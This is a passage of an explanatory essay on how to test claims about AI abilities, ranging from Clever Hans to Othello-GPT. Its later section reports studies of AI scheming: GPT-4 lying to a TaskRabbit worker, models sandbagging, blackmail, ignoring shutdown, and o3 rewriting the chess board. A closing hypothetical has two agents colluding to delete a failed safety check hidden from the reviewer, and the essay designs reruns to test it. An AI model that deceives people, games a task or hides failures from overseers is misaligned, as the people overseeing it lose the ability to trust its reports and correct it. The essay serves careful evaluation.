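If kappa is low, the two systems probably differ in some way that affects their answers, unless either is just making random slips. A high kappa is harder to interpret because questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two quite different systems get all the easy questions right, and each misses 60% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each is again 80% accurate. They both miss 18 questions and both get 108 right, so they agree on 126 of the 150, or 84%. Kappa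 is again 0.5, even though the systems have only their difficulty with the same questions in common.

Systems can also share errors because they learned from the same data, as probably happened with BERT and the older models that failed on the same misleading sentence pairs. Even a kappa of 1 would only show that two systems fail on the same questions in that test. They might still compute their answers differently or fail differently on other questions. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, so we should expect it to share many of their errors whatever process it uses.

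## What the cases share and how the tests compare

In all eight cases, a system's output suggested a conclusion that the output alone could not support.

| Case | What people saw | What they concluded | The test that decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | A horse tapping right answers | He can calculate | Questioners who did not know the answer, then false signals | He watched the questioner's head |
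| ELIZA and PARRY | Replies like a therapist's or a patient's | The programs understand, or work as a patient's mind does | Reading ELIZA's rules; making PARRY's replies random | ELIZA ignored meaning; experts spotted the random version no better |
| Bob and Alice | Odd, repetitive English | They invented a language | None; researchers altered messages between similar agents | Unknown for Bob and Alice; most changes had no effect on the similar agents |
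| Moltbook | Posts about religion and revolt | Agents had formed a society | Comparing agents' posts before and after contact | Little sign of lasting influence |
| ChatGPT's imitators | Answers that read like ChatGPT's | They are nearly as capable | Questions with known answers | They had copied the style but not the knowledge |
| Chains of thought | Text like a person's working | The model reasons as written | Training on the wrong working; planting hints | Writing helps, but the text can be irrelevant or incomplete |
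| Addition and Othello | Right sums and legal moves | The school method, or mere statistics | Tracing and editing internal activity | An unexpected way of adding; a board the network used |
| Centaur | Good predictions of human choices | It works like a human mind | Removing the task; giving it long lists of digits | It often predicted well without the task and lacked human memory limits |

The observers judged what else a horse or a language model could do from its answers, as they would with a person. This works well for people because they share most of their underlying mental mechanisms and differ mainly in what they have learned. It does not work for the horse or the model, but nothing in their behaviour shows the observer this.

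Once people believed a system had an ability, they often used that ability to explain its failures too, as when they took Hans's mistakes for pranks. Sceptics could be just as hasty, and some accused von Osten of fraud.

The tests had very different results. ELIZA had no understanding of English. Hans's real ability was seeing small movements. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add, though not in the way it described, and Othello-GPT had an internal representation of the board, as one might expect of a player. These differences matter to anyone who relies on such a system. Hans was useless as a calculator because he needed someone present who already knew the answer. Someone who only wants a sum from Haiku can ignore its method, but someone who uses its explanation to trace a mistake may look in the wrong place.

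### What each test can settle

A system passes the first, second and fifth tests if it still performs well. It passes the third and sixth if its behaviour changes as predicted, and the fourth if its errors match those of the system it resembles.

| Test | Claim it can settle | Cost | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cue | The system needs this cue | Low | It can do without the cue, but may use another | It probably used the cue, unless the task also became harder |
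| Perturb the items | A known shortcut explains the answers | Low to moderate, since someone must write matched items | That shortcut is not enough to explain them | If the errors are the ones the shortcut predicts, it was probably using it |
| Change a message or written step | The text affects what follows | Moderate, since the system must run many times | The text has an effect, though perhaps not through its meaning | The text may be idle, or the same information may be available elsewhere |
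| Compare errors | Two systems work differently | Moderate, since it needs answers to each question from both | They may work alike, or find the same questions hard | They probably differ in process, limits or input |
| Try a new task | The ability extends beyond the original test | Moderate to high | The ability is broader than the test showed | It is narrow, or the new task needs something the system lacks |
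| Edit internal activity | The system uses a particular structure | High, since it needs access to the network and skilled work | The structure helps to produce this behaviour | The structure may be idle, or the edit may have missed a copy |

The best test depends on the claim. Researchers should start with new tasks and perturbed items to find out what a system can do, because these test the ability directly. Editing the network is the least useful test for this, since a system can do a job well however it works inside. But editing gives the strongest evidence of how the system works. Removing or faking a cue is next best if researchers already suspect one, and comparing errors is useful if they don't. They have to change the text of a message or chain of thought to find out whether it affected what followed.

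Each of these tests can mislead. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, by Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), describes models that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Guessing would have scored 25%. The models scored 65.7% normally and 52.9% when they saw only the possible answers. Kodner and colleagues attribute most of the performance to patterns in the answers, which would account for 27.9 of the 40.7 points above guessing, or about 69%. But the 52.9% score only shows how well the models could do without the picture or the question. When they had both, they may have used them even for questions they could have answered without them.

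Perturbed items rule out only the shortcuts their designers thought of. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, checks whether a model prefers a correct sentence to an incorrect one. Some of its items are meant to test whether a model can match a verb to a distant subject. Kodner and colleagues found that the subject and verb were next to each other in two thirds of these sentences. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the subject was always the first noun. A model could therefore get every item right by matching the verb to the first noun. This rule would fail on a sentence such as "Near the senators, a niece is waiting", where the first noun is not the subject.

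A test that changes a message can miss the message's influence if the same information appears elsewhere. Suppose one agent posts a plan on a shared board and also saves it in a file that its partner reads. If a researcher deletes only the post, the partner behaves the same way, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it ignores the plan. Removing both copies would show whether the partner uses the plan.

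Errors can reveal differences that accuracy scores don't show. Children learning English often say "feeled" for "felt", applying the regular rule to an irregular verb. In studies of several languages, such forms make up 5% to 10% of what children produce. Children very rarely make the opposite mistake of applying an irregular pattern to a regular verb, such as "wang" for "winged", which accounts for under 0.2% in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks had become much more accurate at forming past tenses over several decades but still did not show the same imbalance. This is good evidence that those networks learned past tenses differently from children.

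But errors can also differ because the inputs differ. Early language models often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. They received words in chunks of several letters, so they could not directly see the individual letters. The mistake is weak evidence of how they would reason about a problem they could see properly.

New tasks can expose surprising gaps in what a system can do. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes Go programs that played better than any human but were weak against encirclement, an easily detected strategy. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on a program that learned Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A popular video said the program had realised that the best technique was to dig a tunnel. Marcus replied that tests on slightly altered games often showed that such programs had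 learned very superficial solutions. These failures are evidence against the claim that the programs had grasped general concepts, but they could still win the games they had trained on.

### Whether to trust a pass or a failure

Warstadt and Bowman find a network's successes more informative than its failures, because one network that learns a task shows that some network can, while a failure may only reflect the limits of current technology. Kodner and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a success may come from a shortcut, and that even a real one doesn't show that the network works as people do. A failure at least shows that this network, trained in this way, is a poor model of human cognition.

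Each side is right about a different claim. One well-controlled success is enough to show that a system can do something, while a failure doesn't prove that it can't. But a success is only weak evidence that the system works as a person does, and the right kind of failure can be strong evidence that it doesn't.

A system may also fail because of a bad prompt or an unsuitable format. Apple's researchers marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, and ChatGPT's imitators may have lost marks for giving the right answer inside a long paragraph. Researchers can guard against this by giving the same test to a system known to have the ability. If it fails too, the test is probably at fault. They can also try several wordings and check whether a rival explanation predicts the errors, as one did for Hans.

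### When the mechanism matters

Kodner and colleagues were replying to Steven Piantadosi's argument that modern language models refute the linguist Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin's *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). Two clocks look the same from outside and show the same time, but one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other works the same way. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

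In a public discussion, Rosa Cao of Stanford put to Piantadosi the similar case of two students who get the same exam mark, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. Kodner and colleagues add that nobody would see a jet fly and conclude that birds burn jet fuel.

They also give positive reasons to think that language models and people differ. Children hear at most about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. The models learn by a method that neuroscientists consider implausible for the brain, and they can recall thousands of earlier words exactly. These differences are good evidence about how models and people learn and what they can remember, but weaker evidence about what they have learned, because people with very different schooling can arrive at the same way of solving a problem.

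On the other side, critics can use the charge of "mere imitation" in a way that no evidence could answer. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, describes a critic who is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being cannot have some ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic relabels it as imitation. Gilestro accepts that any of these moves can be reasonable by itself. They become a trap when no possible result would change the critic's mind.

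Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772, printers refused to believe she had written it, and eighteen prominent men examined her before vouching for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about AI.

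He offers a checklist of seven questions for critics. He considers a bad answer to any of these three enough to reveal the trap:

- What evidence would change your mind?
- Is the missing quality something nobody could observe?
- Does your conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does?

The other four reveal it only if the critic relies on such objections wholesale:

- Would you apply the same standard to people?
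- Did you change the criteria after the system met them?
- Are you objecting to how the system works rather than what it does?
- Do you treat having learned from examples as a disqualification?

Gilestro reduces the first three questions to one challenge. Suppose language models keep improving until they match human experts on new problems. What would they have to do before the critic stopped calling it mimicry? The answer must be a test that someone could run, that applies equally to people and animals, and that is fixed before the results come in.

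His main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, language models process only the form of texts, and so language models are not intelligent. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gilestro objects that Floridi names no observation that would show a model processing meanings. However well a model does, its success can be described as more processing of form. Gilestro promises to withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender supplies such a criterion.

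This is a fair demand, but meeting it would not settle the dispute. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, yet it used an internal representation of the board to choose new ones. Someone could say that this representation gives the moves a meaning, or that it is just another pattern in form. Both sides would have to say which description fits such a representation before more experiments could help them.

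In the odds calculation, an undetectable "real understanding" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no observation can count for or against it. Gilestro does not object to hidden causes such as electrons, which nobody can see but which affect what physicists measure.

He also accepts scepticism from critics who say what result would remove their doubt. They may doubt that a model's words are connected to the world, or suspect that high scores reflect fluency and practice with tests.

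The checklist works less well for claims about mechanism. Asking how a system works is a warning sign if the dispute is about what it can do, but it is the right question if the dispute is about whether it works as people do. Knowing the mechanism can also settle a dispute about function. For example, reading ELIZA's rules is enough to show that it doesn't understand the word "unhappy". The checklist should apply to believers as well. Hans's supporters could explain his mistakes as pranks, so they would have had trouble naming one that would count against him.

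One of Gilestro's own examples shows how two claims can get mixed up. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, six language models rated the credibility of news sources. They agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues attributed the models' results to word associations and wrote of an "illusion of knowledge". Gilestro calls this a double standard, since the models did better than the people. Both could be partly right. The models may have learned the reputations of well-known outlets from their training text, which would make them useful for rating those outlets but much worse at judging new ones. Testing them on new outlets would show whether that is so.

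### Planes, birds and untried conditions

More careful vocabulary removes part of the disagreement. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do). A system could have either without the other. They define mimicry as reproducing the visible signs of an ability without the mechanism the ability is "ordinarily taken to require". On this definition, mimicry is not an insult, and a system that mimics an ability may be more useful than one that has it.

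The definition makes the charge testable, but someone still has to decide which mechanism an ability requires. Haiku mimicked addition when it added 36 and 59 if addition requires carrying the 1, but it may not have mimicked it if addition requires only a general way to get correct sums. Subasioglu and Subasioglu favour judging systems by their internal organisation, and they note that a test score mixes an ability with exposure to the material. A student may fail a question because nobody taught them the subject, or pass because they have seen the question before, regardless of how capable they are.

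Given these distinctions, most of what the two sides say is compatible. Kodner and colleagues argue mainly about human-like processes, and Gilestro about what systems can do. A plane doesn't have to fly like a bird to carry passengers. People can often ignore how a system works if they use it under tested conditions or can check every answer.

The mechanism matters when someone wants to predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. An engineer who needs to know whether a plane can fly in thinner air than any test flight has reached must understand its wings and engines. Cao's two students have the same mark, but only one is likely to do well with nobody to copy from. Their marks could not show this difference because students could copy throughout the exam.

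Broader tests can also help narrow down how a system works. Each new condition in which a system succeeds rules out some mechanisms that would have failed there. A long conversation, for example, rules out a lookup table, because the table would be too large to build. But no set of tests covers every condition, and knowing the mechanism helps researchers decide which conditions to try next.

### Over-attribution in safety evaluations

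AI safety evaluators often need to predict from laboratory tests whether a model might deceive people or escape control in untried conditions outside the laboratory. If they credit a model with dangerous abilities it doesn't have, they may hold back a useful system or neglect more ordinary harms. The results could be much worse if they miss a real ability.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) worry about the first mistake. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her teachers took this as evidence of language. But researchers had not worked out how often such apt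 combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he studied the videos, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was mostly repeated requests for an orange, which a chimpanzee could produce by signing more or less at random until the treat arrived.

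Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in well-known stories about AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, and telling the worker that it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had.

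In some studies the model may just have been following instructions. When researchers tell a model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, it does, which shows that it can hide an ability but gives little evidence about whether it would do so unasked. Summerfield and colleagues call the first capability and the second propensity. They make a similar point about an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee, because the experiment's designers had closed off other ways to reach the goal.

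One proposed test checks whether an alarming result depends on the alarming scenario. Suppose a model is told both to finish a task and to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Researchers could give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it is just as inconsistent about which instruction it follows, the experiment probably measured how it handles contradictions. If it is much more inconsistent in the shutdown case, the difference needs another explanation.

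Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in a study of chess against a strong program, where it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek's R1 tried this in 8%. But Summerfield's group objects that the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

Other critics of over-attribution go further. As Rushing reconstructs their rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think it relevant. One such reason might be symbol grounding, a connection between the system's words and things in the world. He shows that the rule leads to an absurd result.

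Suppose 100 systems pass a language test and 100 fail. According to the rule, passing alone tells us nothing, so the same share of each group must understand language, say half. The critics also believe that grounding makes understanding more likely, and that among systems with or without grounding, those that pass are more likely to understand:

| | Share that understand, with grounding | Share that understand, without grounding | Systems with grounding |
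|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that pass | 90% | 40% | 20 |
| 100 that fail | 60% | 20% | 75 |

Only the numbers in the last column make the total 50 in both groups. Among the systems that pass, for example, 90% of 20 is 18 and 40% of 80 is 32, which add up to 50. So the systems that fail the test must have grounding much more often than those that pass, which nobody believes. The argument works for any numbers that meet the same conditions.

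Rushing also rejects a milder rule that behaviour is very weak evidence. He argues that this rule leads to much the same absurdity unless the behaviour is very common, and he finds it implausible that sophisticated behaviour is common. His argument is less convincing for fluent text, which is very common among language models. Fluency can be weak evidence even though success on a hard new problem is strong evidence.

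His own proposal is to ask how each plausible theory of a system would explain the behaviour, and to change one's confidence in the theories if the behaviour is surprising. This gives evaluators a reason to take alarming logs seriously without accepting them at face value. The year after Summerfield and colleagues published their criticism, agents in an OpenAI test broke into a real company, so evaluators can't assume that such messages are only talk.

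### A log that sounds like two AIs plotting

Suppose two AI agents are preparing a software release. Agent A tells agent B that the reviewer shouldn't have to see this and asks B to clear the record. B agrees and deletes the record of a failed safety check. An engineer finds the log and says it sounds like two AIs plotting.

The engineer should first turn "they are plotting" into a claim that a test could refute. The phrase might mean that the agents resent people, which the log can't show. A better claim is that A's message leads B to hide failed checks from the reviewer, although nobody told either agent to.

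The engineer should next list what else could have produced the log. A person may have written A's message, or the agents' instructions may have asked for short reports or set up a role-play. Reading the instructions and access records may settle this in minutes. The engineer should also ask how many logs people searched before finding this one. If one ordinary exchange in 10,000 sounds sinister, a search through 50,000 will turn up about five.

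If nothing in the records explains the log, several possibilities remain. B may delete records whenever A asks, whatever they contain, or clear all old records without being asked. It may also hide failures by itself, which would be worrying but would not involve A. The engineer can distinguish these in a safe copy of the system by changing A's message and the result of the check:

| Rerun | A and B hide failures together | B obeys any request from A | B clears all records | B hides failures alone |
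|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's message, failed check | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Neutral message, failed check | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes |
| A's message, passed check | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |

B deletes the record in the original situation under all four explanations, so only the other two reruns can tell them apart. The engineer should also let A write its own messages after passed and failed checks, to see whether A asks for deletion mainly after failures.

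Before running anything, the engineer writes down what will count as each result. For example, with 20 runs in each condition, 15 or more deletions could count as "deletes", 5 or fewer as "keeps", and anything between as unclear. Without these thresholds, the engineer could easily read 9 deletions as support for whichever explanation already seemed right.

The engineer also estimates how probable each pattern is. Suppose the chance of joint hiding is 10% at the start, and the pattern in that column would appear in 60% of such experiments if the explanation is right and in 6% if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so finding the pattern would raise the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Suppose instead that B deletes the record whenever A asks, even after a passed check. If that pattern has a probability of 6% under joint hiding and 30% otherwise, the chance of joint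 hiding falls to about 2%.

These probabilities are rough guesses, and the agents might behave differently if they can tell that the copy is a test. The engineer can make the copy more realistic and repeat the experiment with other kinds of record. The engineer doesn't need to wait for the results before taking away the agents' permission to delete safety records, since a 10% chance that they are hiding failures is reason enough.
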